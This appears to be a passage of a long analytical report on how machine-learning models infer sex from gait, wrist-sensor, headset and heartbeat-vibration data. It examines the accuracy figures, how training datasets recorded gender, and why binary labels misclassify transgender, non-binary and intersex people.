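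The researchers recorded 1,652 men and 1,762 women aged 20 to 79 from a long-term health study in Israel. A single depth camera faced each participant during five tasks: walking on a treadmill at 3 km/h, walking on it at their own pace, walking on the spot, repeatedly standing up from a chair, and standing still with eyes closed. The camera's software located 32 joints 30 times a second. The researchers dropped six hand joints, which the camera tracked poorly, leaving 26.

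They then centred every skeleton on the pelvis and divided its coordinates by the distance to the furthest joint. This removes body size, so a tall person and a short person with the same proportions end up with the same skeleton. The proportions remain, including shoulder width relative to the hips or legs.

A neural network was trained to fill gaps in the recordings, a method called masked reconstruction, without being told any participant's sex. The software split the body into six regions (each leg, each arm, the torso and the head) and blanked out four at random for 16 frames at a time, or about half a second. It also blanked out 5% of whole frames and sometimes added random noise. In all, about 70% of the signal was missing. Training adjusted the network until its estimates were off by about 8 mm on average. To place a hidden leg correctly from a visible arm and torso, a network has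 to encode how long the parts of a body are and how they move together.

The team summarised the trained network's internal values separately for the head, torso, arms and legs to produce an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each recording. They fitted standard classifiers to these numbers and averaged each person's predictions over the tasks. The AUROC for sex was 0.997.

For comparison, they fitted the same kinds of classifier to measures specialists had designed by hand, including cadence, stride length, arm swing and body sway. They began with 672 measures, merged near-duplicates, kept 139, and added height. The AUROC was 0.963. In random pairs of one man and one woman, the hand-made measures would put about 37 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order, and the embedding about 3. The embedding did better than the hand-made measures even though it did not have height, a strong cue to sex, added to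 it.

Results for single tasks suggest that the model relies partly on body proportions and posture, so its accuracy does not show that men and women have almost perfectly distinct ways of walking. Gabet and colleagues give the AUROC for every individual task as above 0.95 in one place and above 0.91 in another. Even the lower figure is high for standing still with eyes closed, when a participant shows little besides proportions, posture and a slight sway. Men swayed further from front to back, by 307 mm against 282 mm for women, but people of the same sex varied by about 100 mm, so sway is a weak cue. Proportions and posture are probably the main cues in that task, and they are equally available when the person walks. The embedding also predicted body mass index with a correlation of about 0.9, so the skeleton retains much information about a person's build even after rescaling.

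The result comes from one camera model and one group of mostly healthy adults, predominantly of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. Gabet and colleagues say that moving the gait model to other cameras would take substantial work, so its AUROC on a street camera is unknown.

### How weak cues add up

No single measure in the study comes close to 0.997. On the treadmill at 3 km/h, men took strides of 1.06 m on average and women 0.99 m. Suppose that strides in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.07 m. The two averages are then exactly one standard deviation apart. A program that answers "male" for any stride longer than the midpoint, 1.025 m, is right about 69% of the time. In general, if d is the number of standard deviations between the averages,

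accuracy = Φ(d/2) and AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1, the AUROC is 0.76.

Suppose the program has 16 cues of this strength that are independent, meaning that among people of the same sex, knowing one cue doesn't help predict the others. Adding them up makes the gap between the averages 16 times as large but the spread only four times as large, because a person who is high on some cues is usually low on others. So d rises from 1 to 4, which gives an accuracy of about 98% and an AUROC of 0.998. By the same formulas, the foundation model's AUROC of 0.997 corresponds to about 15 such cues and an accuracy of about 97%. The 139 hand-made measures plus height correspond to only about six cues and an accuracy of about 90%.

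The assumed spread is slightly generous. At a fixed 3 km/h, stride length in metres is 100 divided by cadence, so the two measures provide only one cue. Men's cadence averaged 94.4 steps per minute with a standard deviation of 8.4, which implies a spread in stride length of about 0.09 m. If the women's spread was similar, the midpoint rule would be right about 65% of the time, and 98% accuracy would require nearly 30 independent cues.

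Real cues also overlap, since people with long legs tend to be taller and take longer strides. If each pair of the original 16 cues had a correlation of only 0.2 within each sex, accuracy would fall from 98% to 84%. This is one reason a long list of hand-made measures can provide only as much information as a few independent ones. Because of this overlap, near-perfect accuracy requires information from many parts of the body, and the errors fall on people whose cues mostly resemble those of the other sex. Someone with one unusual trait, such as a woman with a long stride, will usually still be given the label recorded in her file.

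### Skeleton or habit

The first five rows below list average differences between men and women, which Bobbert and colleagues take from earlier research. The last column is an inference about where each difference comes from.

| Cue | Average difference | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Men are taller | Skeleton |
| Shoulder width, alone or relative to the hips | Men's is greater | Skeleton |
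| Stride length and cadence | Men take longer and fewer steps | Leg length, with some habit |
| Sideways sway | Men sway more at the shoulders and less at the hips | Habit, within limits that the skeleton sets |
| Elbow position | Men hold their elbows further from the body | Habit and build |
| Outline of hair and clothes | Varies with fashion | Styling; absent from skeleton data |

The middle rows are hard to classify, and researchers sort them differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) lists stride length and cadence among static parameters of the body, although both describe how someone moves. This makes some sense for stride length. Men's strides in the foundation model's cohort were 7% longer than women's, and the men in Bobbert's small group were 6.5% taller than the women. These are different people, but the similar percentages suggest that longer legs could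 explain most of the difference in stride length, and habit little of it.

Hip sway and shoulder swagger are more likely to be habits, and Johnson and Tassinary's observers read them as masculine or feminine. It is not known how much these movements contribute to the score of 0.997. Gabet and colleagues hid parts of the body to see which ones mattered, but they report the results for health measures and not for sex. Hiding a limb also removes its length along with its movement, so it would not show how much the movement alone contributes. A better test would copy Bobbert's experiment by fitting one sex classifier to single frames and another to whole sequences from the same people, then comparing their errors.

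## How sex is inferred from phones, watches and headsets

A phone in a pocket records only its own movement, not its owner's outline, hair or clothes. That gives a classifier much less information than a skeleton recording does, and the older systems made many mistakes. But by 2026, recordings from a single wrist gave an AUROC for sex of 0.996, almost the same as the 0.997 that Gabet and colleagues obtained with a depth camera.

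### What the sensors measure

An accelerometer contains a tiny weight on springs. When the device speeds up, slows down or changes direction, the weight lags behind, and a circuit converts the lag into a measurement of acceleration along three perpendicular axes. Gravity also acts on the weight, so a phone lying still on a table measures 1 g (the usual unit of acceleration) along the vertical axis. The readings at rest therefore show the phone's tilt. A gyroscope measures how fast the device rotates about each axis.

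A phone in a walker's trouser pocket registers about two jolts a second, one for each footfall. Their strength, shape and timing depend on the walker's weight, leg length and manner of walking, but also on the shoes, the floor and how loosely the phone sits in the pocket. A watch also picks up the slower swing of the arm. Build affects the signal even though neither sensor measures features such as shoulder width directly. For example, a long arm, like a long pendulum, tends to swing more slowly than a short one.

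Software turns these readings into a label in stages. It first cuts the recording into windows, which are stretches of equal length. To tell activities such as walking and ironing apart, Wang and colleagues used windows of 60 seconds with ten readings a second, or 600 readings per axis. The older method condenses each window into features that engineers choose by hand. In this case there were 22: the average, spread and range of each axis, how closely each pair of axes moves together, and ten figures based on the overall strength of the acceleration,

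m = √(x² + y² + z²),

where x, y and z are the readings on the three axes. This quantity stays the same whichever way round the device sits, which helps because people drop phones into pockets at any angle. Three of the ten figures describe rhythm, including the two strongest frequencies in the window.

A classifier then weighs these features, or a neural network derives its own from the readings. Either way, the software can process many windows from one person and average the results. This removes much of the random error in single windows, but not errors that come from a person's build or habits, because those recur in every window.

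### Belts, pockets and the 2019 competition

The first attempts involved few people. *One small step for a man* (2015) estimated gender, age and height from a single step and a single sensor. According to *Predicting physiological developments from human gait using smartphone sensor data* (2017), the 2015 study had 26 participants, so each accounted for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. The 2017 paper used phones because they are more convenient for recording than separate sensors. It also argued that sensors can capture finer details of a walk than pictures, which show only its outward form.

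In 2014, researchers at Osaka University published what they called the largest database of gait recordings from inertial sensors, to test gait as a way to verify someone's identity. In 2019, teams competed to estimate age and gender from wearable sensors, and Ahad and colleagues described the competition a year later in *Wearable sensor-based gait analysis for age and gender estimation*. The team Krohn describes, which averaged three predictions for each walker, entered this competition.

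The task was still difficult five years after the competition. *A Framework For Gait-Based User Demography Estimation Using Inertial Sensors* used recordings from the Osaka group, and its pelvis classifier reached only 76%. In a short walk, it is hard for software to separate the effects of someone's body from those of their shoes, their pace that day and the exact position of the sensor.

### Headsets

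Virtual reality headsets combine several sensors to track the position and direction of the wearer's head and two hand controllers 60 to 144 times a second. Basic models do not track the hips or legs. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) tested which personal attributes can be inferred from head and hand movements alone. They surveyed 1,006 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music, and downloaded up to 100 public recordings per player. They used the first 1,024 frames of each recording, which covered between 7 and 17 seconds of play, with 21 numbers per frame. They classified each recording with a neural network and averaged its outputs for each player.

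The network gave the right sex for 56.5% of recordings and 63.0% of players, where guessing would score 50%. The second figure comes from 100 tests of individual players, so chance could shift it by nine or ten points either way. In 1977, Kozlowski and Cutting's observers identified sex from moving dots just as accurately.

The same method told tall players from short ones 86.7% of the time. Its result for sex was weak by comparison, even though height is a strong cue to sex. Part of the gap arose because the team left out players of middling height, which made the height task easier. The network also had few women to learn from. Over 80% of respondents were men, which left at most about 150 women, and the team had to hold some of them back for testing. The game may matter too, since everyone who plays a given song has to make the same cuts at the same moments, which leaves less room for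 personal style.

The 63% is probably well below what a headset could reveal, because Nair and colleagues were not looking for the best method for any one trait. They cite an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that inferred gender accurately for about 35 people, although it used eye tracking as well. Nair and colleagues also used only data that a game sends to other players. Few players know what this data can reveal, and the researchers call for filters that would hide personal traits without spoiling the game.

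### A day of wrist movement

Wang and colleagues had far more data for Sensori, drawn from four health studies whose participants wore a research-grade accelerometer on one wrist for about a week of daily life. After the team discarded days with less than 22 hours of wear and other faulty recordings, 122,640 people and 683,617 days remained.

At ten readings a second, a day has 864,000 readings per axis, far more than earlier movement models usually handle. Sensori condenses each minute into a list of numbers, then averages the lists within each five-minute block, giving 288 blocks for the day. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adjusts the numbers for each block based on all the others. Sensori then averages the 288 results to produce the embedding of 768 numbers.

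The team trained the network on two tasks, using data from 91,037 people in the British and Chinese studies without sex labels. In the first task, the software hid half of the blocks, and the network had to pick the right content for each gap from 31 candidates, 30 of which came from elsewhere in the same day. The second task began only in the last 50 of 300 training rounds. The network received two days of data from each of 54 people and had to match the days that belonged to the same person.

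Matching days rewards the network for encoding whatever stays the same about a person, such as arm length, a job or a bad knee, any of which may differ on average between men and women. But trials on 10,000 participants suggest that most of the network's ability to infer sex comes from filling gaps. A smaller version trained only to fill gaps scored 0.891 for sex on the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Adding the matching exercise late in training raised the score to 0.903, and doubling the size of the network raised it to 0.930. A network trained only to reconstruct movement therefore picks up a great deal about sex, even if its builders don't intend it.

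To predict sex, the team averaged each person's embeddings over all available days and applied the formula they had fitted to British participants. A single day of data worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.995 in the British test. The table compares Sensori's predictions with those from the same kind of formula given only the average and spread of acceleration, which measure how intensely someone moves.

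| Study | People | AUROC, Sensori | AUROC, intensity only | Accuracy implied by Sensori's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 94,089 | 0.996 | 0.63 | 97% |
| English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (ELSA) | 3,320 | 0.988 | 0.60 | 94% |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, US (NHANES) | 4,605 | 0.976 | 0.54 | 92% |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | 20,626 | 0.969 | 0.64 | 91% |

The tests on the British and Chinese biobanks used only about a fifth of these people, none of whom were in the training data. The network had not been trained on any data from the other two studies. The American survey also used a different manufacturer's sensor, worn on the non-dominant wrist instead of the dominant one, so the result does not depend on a single device.

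The AUROC was lowest in China, although the network had trained on other people from the same Chinese study. The formula, which was fitted to British participants, may give the wrong weight to some of the 768 numbers, or men and women in the Chinese study may move more alike. Fitting a new formula to Chinese participants would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### From AUROC to wrong labels

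The accuracies in the table are estimates, because Wang and colleagues report the AUROC for the finished model and not the share of people it labels correctly. The estimates assume that the scores of men and women follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the cut-off lies midway between the two averages. The formulas for combining weak cues then give

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ: it gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of cases lies. For UK Biobank, Φ⁻¹(0.996) is 2.65. Dividing by √2 gives 1.88, and 97% of the curve lies below that point. For China the steps are 1.87, 1.32 and 91%.

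An AUROC of 0.969 implies about three times as many errors as the slightly higher 0.996, roughly nine per 100 people instead of three. The intensity figures imply accuracies of only 52% to 60%. Under the same assumptions, the pelvis classifier's 76% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84.

Accuracy can be lower than these estimates even when the AUROC is unchanged. If everyone in the Chinese study scored half a standard deviation more "female" than British people of the same sex, and the developers kept the British cut-off, the order of the scores would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.969. But the classifier would mislabel about 21% of men and 3% of women, and overall accuracy would fall to 88% in a group with equal numbers of each. The commercial face services seem to have had similarly skewed cut-offs, which favoured one label or the other. A developer can correct this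 by choosing a new cut-off for each population, which requires some people whose labels are already known.

### What Sensori may pick up

The low scores for intensity show that neither sex is simply more active than the other. Other daily totals are not much more informative. In UK Biobank, predictions based on age, sex and body mass index together had a correlation of only 0.28 with daily step count and 0.16 with total sleep time, so men and women must overlap heavily on both.

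The information presumably lies in finer patterns of at least two kinds. Some are mechanical, because the length and weight of an arm or the force of a footstep affects every movement. Others are social. Wang and colleagues point out that the wrist is involved in eating, working and caregiving, and men and women divide paid work, housework and care unevenly. A classifier could learn to associate an hour of cooking with women without encoding anything about bodies.

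The two kinds of cue would lead to different mistakes. If Sensori relied on routine, a man who stays at home with small children might score more like a woman, and accuracy should fall in places with a different division of labour. Accuracy fell only slightly in China and the United States, which suggests that at least part of the signal is physical. This is weak evidence, because housework may be divided similarly in all three countries, especially among older people, and the median age ranged from 59 in the American group to 69 in ELSA. A test on people in their twenties, or on recordings of men and women doing identical tasks, would be more informative.

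### How the four studies recorded sex

Each study gave Wang and colleagues a sex field with two usable values. UK Biobank's comes from the registry entry that some participants corrected. The Chinese study's field is called "is_female", and ELSA's is "indsex", with 1 for male and 2 for female. The American survey uses the same codes in "RIAGENDR", which the team treats as sex although the name suggests gender. The team does not explain whether a participant, an interviewer or an official record supplied the answer in the last three studies.

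The test excluded anyone without a usable value. The paper does not mention transgender participants. A trans man could be recorded as female in one study and male in another, depending on what each study's staff asked and how he answered.

### Heartbeats in a resting wrist

An accelerometer can reveal sex even when its wearer is hardly moving. The body recoils slightly each time the heart pumps blood, and a sensor on a resting wrist can record this movement as a ballistocardiogram. Abbaspourazad, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Apple on these recordings in *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation*. Apple Watches collected the data in 60-second recordings, which they make several times a day while the wearer is nearly still.

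The watch also has an optical sensor that shines green light into the skin and measures the pulse. Its signal is cleaner than the accelerometer's, but it uses much more power. The Apple team therefore used optical recordings to help train a network that needs only accelerometer data. They first trained a network on the optical recordings by hiding 80% of each one and making the network fill in the rest. Then they trained a second network to produce a matching embedding from the accelerometer recording of the same minute, using about 20 million pairs of recordings from 172,318 people. With only an accelerometer embedding, they could then pick out the optical recording from the same minute among some 19,000 candidates with 99% accuracy.

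The finished model needs only accelerometer data. When Abbaspourazad and colleagues averaged each participant's recordings, the model's AUROC for sex was 0.99, which implies an accuracy of about 95%. The cue must be in the shape and rhythm of the vibration rather than its strength, because they rescaled every recording to the same average and spread. They do not identify which details matter for sex.

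The optical sensor was barely needed. A network trained on the accelerometer alone reached 0.98 when it learned to match two distorted copies of the same recording, but 0.87 when it learned by filling gaps. The team attributes the difference to gap-filling working better on clean signals than on noisy ones. A weak result from one training method is therefore poor evidence that a sensor carries little information about sex.

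Apple specifies its target label more explicitly than the four health studies do. Participants reported their own "biological sex", which the paper defines as sex assigned at birth, and the test had two classes, male and female.

Nothing in these recordings resembles a walk, so walking differently would not change them. Sensori may use some of the same information, since its recordings include the night and keep vibrations as slow as the basic rhythm of the pulse. Wang and colleagues do not report results by hour or activity, so nobody knows how much of the 0.996 comes from walking.

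### Daily summaries and general models

Many apps receive summaries from a phone or watch rather than raw acceleration data. These summaries include steps per minute, heart rate, hours of sleep and workouts. *OpenMHC* contains this kind of data from the iPhones and Apple Watches of 11,894 people. Some took part for more than ten years, but the median participant contributed only eight days.

Its results for sex use a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is calculated from a ranking of everyone from most to least likely to be male. For each man, the calculation takes the share of men among the people ranked down to and including him, and the AUPRC is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of men in the group. Because 77% of the participants are men, guessing would score about 0.77, compared with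 0.5 on the AUROC.

The best classifier was XGBoost, a decision-tree method that one of the silhouette systems also used. It scored 0.940 with 495 hand-made features. Time resolution appears to matter here too. When the researchers gave one neural network hourly totals instead of minute-by-minute records, its improvement over a simple baseline in predicting age and sex fell by about half, from 40.4% to 21.5%. Fitness watches commonly estimate calories burned from the sex, age and weight entered during setup, so a classifier that uses the calorie data may partly be recovering those entries.

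The researchers also tested whether a general-purpose model could infer someone's sex from a chart. They plotted a week of data in one image, with line graphs of steps, distance, heart rate and energy above coloured strips for sleep and exercise. They then prompted two of Google's Gemini models to predict the person's biological sex from the image. In other trials, they gave the models the week's data as a table of statistics, or ran them as agents with data-analysis tools and three solved examples.

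| Method | AUPRC for sex |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.937 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, chart | 0.762 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, chart | 0.737 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, statistics | 0.726 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, statistics | 0.769 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 0.732 |

These tests covered at most 600 people, each with at least five days of good data in a week. If about 77% of them were men, as in the whole study, none of the Gemini methods did better than guessing "man" every time. The differences between those methods are small enough to be due to chance. XGBoost's score on the same people shows that their data contained information about sex that the general-purpose models failed to extract.

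*OpenMHC* describes the Gemini results as preliminary. The researchers allowed the models very little reasoning before answering the chart and statistics questions, and stronger models might do better. A general model that can write code and has enough labelled recordings could also train a classifier like XGBoost itself, so it wouldn't need to read charts well.

The chart prompt required each reply to end with one of the two labels, so a model had to give one even if it could infer nothing from the graphs.

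## Whether the faults in labels and test sets carry over

Nearly all the face papers that Keyes surveyed treated gender as binary, and motion researchers generally do the same. But they get their labels in different ways, which affects the label they give someone like Sam, the invented man whose hospital file lists him as female. Researchers who ask him will record "male", while those who copy his file will record "female". If a stranger or a face classifier decides, the label will depend on how Sam looks that day.

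### Where motion datasets get their labels

| Dataset | Size | Categories | Source of the gender label | Transgender people identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 124 people | Man, woman | Unclear | No |
| OU-ISIR inertial data | 744 people | Male, female | Visitors' own answers | No |
| OULP-Age | 63,846 people | Male, female | Visitors' own answers, checked by eye | No |
| OU-MVLP | 10,307 people | Male, female | Probably as for OULP-Age | No |
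| DenseGait | 217,000 video clips | 42 appearance attributes | Other software | No |

CASIA-B, the Chinese database that Krohn discusses, covers 93 men and 31 women. Its makers filmed each person ten times from 11 angles, including twice in a long coat and twice with a backpack, for a total of 13,640 recordings. Krohn states that none of the 124 people identifies as non-binary, but the makers did not record whether anyone did, so nobody can tell whether Krohn is right. Because men outnumber women three to one, many studies of gender use only a balanced part of the database, with at most 31 people of each sex.

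The OU-ISIR inertial data came from visitors to a five-day exhibition in Japan. Each visitor wore a belt carrying three motion sensors and a smartphone, walked a short path that included a slope, and gave a gender and an age (Ngo, Makihara and colleagues, 2013, *The largest inertial sensor-based gait database and performance evaluation*). For adults, these answers are a good record of gender identity, at least for men and women. The youngest visitors were two years old, so a parent presumably answered for them.

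The 2019 competition in estimating age and gender used these recordings for training. *Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Analysis for Age and Gender Estimation* (Ahad, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) lists the four labels that the teams received with each recording: an ID number, age, gender and activity. The paper uses "sex" and "gender" interchangeably for the gender label. If Sam had visited the exhibition, his recording would probably be labelled male, with nothing to show that he is transgender.

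Osaka University researchers collected their two large video datasets at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. For OULP-Age, visitors typed in their own gender and age. Some made mistakes, and some children may have walked under a parent's details, so the researchers had annotators check the entries against the pictures for obvious errors. Different annotators then repeated the check, and the researchers deleted anyone whose age or gender either round had marked as wrong. They give the example of a male visitor who had typed "female".

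The check had a sensible purpose, but its result for transgender visitors depended on how strangers saw them. The researchers kept a trans man who typed "male" if the annotators took him for a man, but removed him if he looked obviously female to one of them. The same could happen to a cisgender woman who looked masculine. The dataset therefore contains self-reported gender only for people whose appearance did not clearly contradict it. These people are probably easier for software to classify too, and the researchers removed the others before dividing the data into training and test sets.

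The researchers built OULP-Age to study age estimation, but Ahad and colleagues mention a later network, tested on the same data, that also estimates gender. In their account of collecting OU-MVLP, the researchers do not say who supplied the gender labels or whether anyone checked them. If they followed the same procedure, the silhouette system's accuracy on that dataset was also measured without people whose appearance and stated gender seemed to conflict.

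Sam would probably be labeled female in Apple's data, which record sex assigned at birth, and male in the exhibition data. Two motion classifiers, one tested on each dataset, could therefore give him opposite labels and both be marked correct.

Stored labels can also go out of date. Quaresmini and Zanotti object that gender recognition systems treat gender as static, assigning each person a single label that cannot change. OU-MVLP contains footage of visitors filmed in 2015 and 2016. Any of them who have since come out as transgender are still in the dataset under their earlier label.

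### How many transgender people the datasets contain

None of these projects identified transgender participants, so the claim that their samples are almost entirely cisgender is inferred from the small proportion of transgender people in the general population. The claim is very likely true of all the samples, but small and large datasets have different problems.

If transgender people were as common in CASIA-B as in the American health database (1.11%), a balanced subset of 62 people would have about an even chance of including none. If it included none, no analysis of it could show how a classifier treats transgender people.

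OU-MVLP is large enough to include quite a few transgender people. Ovalle and colleagues cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that found 1.6% of US adults are transgender or non-binary. At that rate, OU-MVLP would include about 165 such people. At the Dutch cohort's rate of roughly one in a thousand, it would include about 11. Neither rate necessarily applies to visitors to a Japanese museum, many of them children, and a check by eye would have removed some. The recordings needed for a rough test may still exist in the dataset, but researchers can't use them that way because nobody asked the visitors whether they were transgender.

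### A walking model trained on the output of face software

In one case, the link between face and motion systems is more direct than a similarity in design. Catruna, Cosma and Radoi, in *From Face to Gait* (2021), used face software to produce the labels for a gait model. They wanted the model to work when a camera cannot see the face, and to avoid labelling thousands of videos by hand.

The researchers ran existing face analysis models on videos of people walking towards the camera and used the output to label those walks. They then extended the labels to walks filmed from other angles, based on similarities in gait, a technique called label propagation. Finally, they trained a model on the labelled walks to infer gender from gait. Engineers call this weak supervision, which means training on labels that are easy to produce but known to contain errors.

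Suppose Sam is in one of the videos and the face software labels him female because of the shape of his jaw. His walk goes into the training data as an example of how a woman walks. If the system recognises a similar gait in a video filmed from behind, it may give that video the same wrong label. The walking model is then trained without his jaw as part of the input, and neither Sam nor anyone who knows him has had a chance to correct the label.

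The finished model had an F1 score of 91%, as good as or better than the face models, and it also worked on people who were facing away from the camera or had their faces covered. This score combines the results for everyone, so it does not show how the model labelled transgender walkers. If the correct labels came from people watching the videos, the score also measures agreement with perceived gender rather than gender identity.

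It may seem odd that a model can do better than the software that labelled its training data. Some simple algebra explains how, and also shows which face errors the walking model is likely to pick up. Take all the walkers who share a certain kind of gait, and let *p* be the share of them who are women. The face software labels a share *a* of women as male and a share *b* of men as female. If its errors have nothing to do with gait, then

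share of these walkers labelled female = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

With enough data, the walking model will output "female" whenever this share is above one half. If the software mislabels the same proportion of men and women, say 10%, the share is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the walking model produces the same outputs as if every label had been right.

Labelling errors do not cancel out if the software errs mostly in one direction. In *Gender Shades*, the error rate for darker-skinned women was as high as 34.7%. If everyone in the videos has darker skin, and the software mislabels women at that rate but never mislabels men, the walking model will classify a gait as female only when more than about 77% (0.5/0.653) of the people who share it are women. It would classify a gait shared by 70 women and 30 men as male. The face software's errors would then carry over to the walking model,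 even though a walk does not show skin colour.

Wrong labels for transgender people are too few to move the model's cut-off between male and female much. Suppose a training set has 10,000 walkers, half of them men, including 50 trans men. At the average error rate of the 2019 face services, the software would label about 15 of the 50 as female, which is 0.3% of all the men. If a trans man walks much like other men, thousands of correct labels outweigh the 15 wrong ones. If he walks much like most women, the model would probably label him female even if all 50 trans men were labelled correctly in the training data. And if trans men had a recognisable gait of their own, 35 of their 50 labels would still be correct.

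Wrong labels in the training data are probably not the main risk for transgender people in a system like this, because transgender people are a small minority and the model learns mainly from everyone else. Wrong labels would do more damage in a test set. If the face software also supplied the test labels, the walking model would gain a point for repeating the software's mistake about Sam and lose one for classifying him correctly.

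Automatic labelling has since spread to much larger collections. *Learning Gait Representations with Noisy Multi-Task Learning*, which cites *From Face to Gait*, introduced DenseGait, a set of 217,000 anonymised clips extracted from video streams. Software tagged each clip with 42 attributes of the person's appearance. DenseGait's makers report that GaitFormer, a model trained on these clips, can accurately identify gender from movement alone. Because the clips are anonymous, nobody can ask the walkers their gender, so the gender labels can only record how the software classified their appearance.

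### What two labels rule out

A program with only the labels "female" and "male" is always wrong about a non-binary person's gender, whether it uses faces, skeleton data or wrist-sensor data, and even if its AUROC is above 0.99.

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the program rates "female" and "male" as equally likely. Such a score does not show that a person is non-binary, since a cisgender man recorded by a faulty sensor might get it too. Krohn points out that one team in the 2019 competition let its estimate of age vary continuously but forced its estimate of gender into two classes. A continuous scale for gender would not have added a third possibility either, since it would still run from one of the two labels to the other.

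Adding a third label helps only if the training data contain examples of it. Quaresmini and Zanotti designed a face classifier that lets people correct its answer to "man", "woman" or "non-binary", but they trained it on a dataset with only two labels, so they acknowledge that its initial accuracy for non-binary people is zero. They found no public dataset they could use instead. The earlier datasets they mention were never released or are no longer available, because their makers typically took the pictures from social networks without consent.

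Krohn cites Wu and colleagues (2020), who assembled a more inclusive set of faces and trained a model that classified non-binary faces with 91.97% accuracy. This shows that engineers can choose to use more than two labels. It is weaker evidence that a face reveals whether someone is non-binary, because a model can score well by learning how the people in one collection happen to look. A similar gait model would have the same problem, and would first need recordings of non-binary people who had agreed to take part.

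Even a long list of labels would not suit everyone. Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a system has put in the wrong category from people who reject being categorised at all. The system could in principle correct its answer for the first group, but any label would be wrong for the second.

### The reply that these systems predict sex

An engineer might answer that the software predicts sex, not gender. On this view, labelling Sam female is correct, and the correct label for a non-binary person is the sex recorded in their file.

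The main reason to doubt this reply is that, as Quaresmini and Zanotti point out, face software measures sex at best, but companies call its output gender. A company that sells "gender recognition" can't wait until someone points out a mistake to say that it meant sex.

They limit their argument to faces and expressly exclude walking. Their point about names applies to any sensor, but their point about features needs some adjustment. They treat the face mainly as evidence of sex, with hairstyle and make-up as possible distractions. Build and habit are much harder to separate in a walk, and some habits, such as swaying the hips, are part of how people express gender. A gait classifier may therefore measure a mixture of sex and gender expression, so neither "sex" nor "gender" is quite the right name for it.

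The reply does succeed, but only when the training labels are actually records of sex, the developer calls the output sex, and whoever uses the output needs to know sex rather than how to address someone. Apple's model meets the first two conditions. If a medical researcher uses such a model to fill in a missing sex field in an anonymous dataset, and it labels a trans man female, it has not misgendered him in any ordinary sense. The label may still mislead the researcher about his body if he takes testosterone.

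For the gait datasets, the reply usually fails at the first condition. The exhibition visitors in Japan gave their gender, and Ngo and colleagues recorded it as gender. The OULP-Age labels are also visitors' own reports, excluding cases where annotators saw an obvious mismatch. *From Face to Gait* takes its labels from the predictions of face software. A developer who trains on any of these datasets and then claims to predict sex is mistaken about the data. The mistake makes no difference for most people, whose sex and gender match, but it matters for transgender people. Their labels in these datasets may reflect identity, appearance or recorded sex, and there is no way to tell which.

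Sex also doesn't always fit into two categories. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that intersex people have physical traits that don't fully match those typical of either sex, and that the sex they are assigned at birth often reflects pressure to choose one of the two. A two-label system can therefore match an intersex person's birth certificate and still misdescribe their body.

### What overall accuracy can reveal about a small group

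Suppose that someone tests a gait classifier on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are transgender men and women, and scores it against their gender identity. It is right about 98% of the other 9,900, which gives 9,702 correct labels. Its overall accuracy then depends on how it labels the remaining 100:

| Transgender people labelled correctly | Total correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 100 | 9,702 | 97.02% |
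| 70, close to the face services' average for trans men | 9,772 | 97.72% |
| 98, the same rate as for everyone else | 9,800 | 98.00% |

A system that misgenders every transgender person scores less than one percentage point lower in overall accuracy than one that classifies them as accurately as anyone else. The camera angle can affect accuracy more. The silhouette system tested on OU-MVLP was 3.5 points more accurate from the side than along the line of walking.

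Readers of a published result have to work in the opposite direction, from the overall figure to the group. If *s* is the share of transgender people in the test, *g* the accuracy for them and *a* the accuracy for everyone else, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s)a + sg.

If the reported accuracy is 97.5% and *s* is 1%, the system could correctly classify 98.5% of cisgender people and no transgender people, or 97.5% of cisgender people and every transgender person. Both 98.5% and 97.5% are ordinary values for *a*, so the reported accuracy gives almost no information about *g*.

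Checking labels by eye can hide even the small drop in the table. If the researchers had removed the 100 transgender people before the test because their entries looked wrong, the system that fails all of them would have scored 98% on the remaining 9,900, the same as the system that treats everyone equally.

The drop would be larger among young adults. Ovalle and colleagues report from the same Pew survey that about 5% of Americans under 30 are transgender or non-binary. If the classifier were wrong about all 500 such people in a group of 10,000 and right about 98% of the rest, its accuracy would be 93.1%. A developer testing on younger users would probably notice a drop of nearly five points, but might attribute it to their shoes or phones unless the developer had also asked them about their gender.

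Even a fall of that size would have been hard to see in the 2019 competition. The test set had 194 recordings from 58 people, 39 of them male and 19 female. Ahad and colleagues put the best team's error rate at 24.23%, or 47 recordings. Each person supplied two to six recordings, so one transgender participant whom the software always misclassified would have added at most six errors.

A useful test would not need to be very large if researchers deliberately recruited transgender people and asked them about their gender. If the true accuracy for trans men were 70%, a test of 100 trans men would usually give a result within nine points of that, which is clearly different from 98%. With only ten, the result could easily be anywhere between 40% and 100%.

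## How transgender people's movement might be classified

Nobody appears to have audited a gait or motion-sensor classifier on people known to be transgender. Searches of a preprint archive, a medical index and the web found no such audit, but the searches were brief and none was specifically for tests of watches or headsets, so one may exist.

For now, the premise that motion systems will fail the same people as earlier gender recognition rests on indirect evidence. Ordinary gait studies don't help much. *Correlation dimension and entropy in the assessment of sex differences* is unusual in stating how its participants identified. It analysed 884 recordings of 25 females, who all identified as women, and 30 males, who all identified as men, so a classifier that followed sex would get the same score as one that followed gender identity.

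### Gestures while sitting

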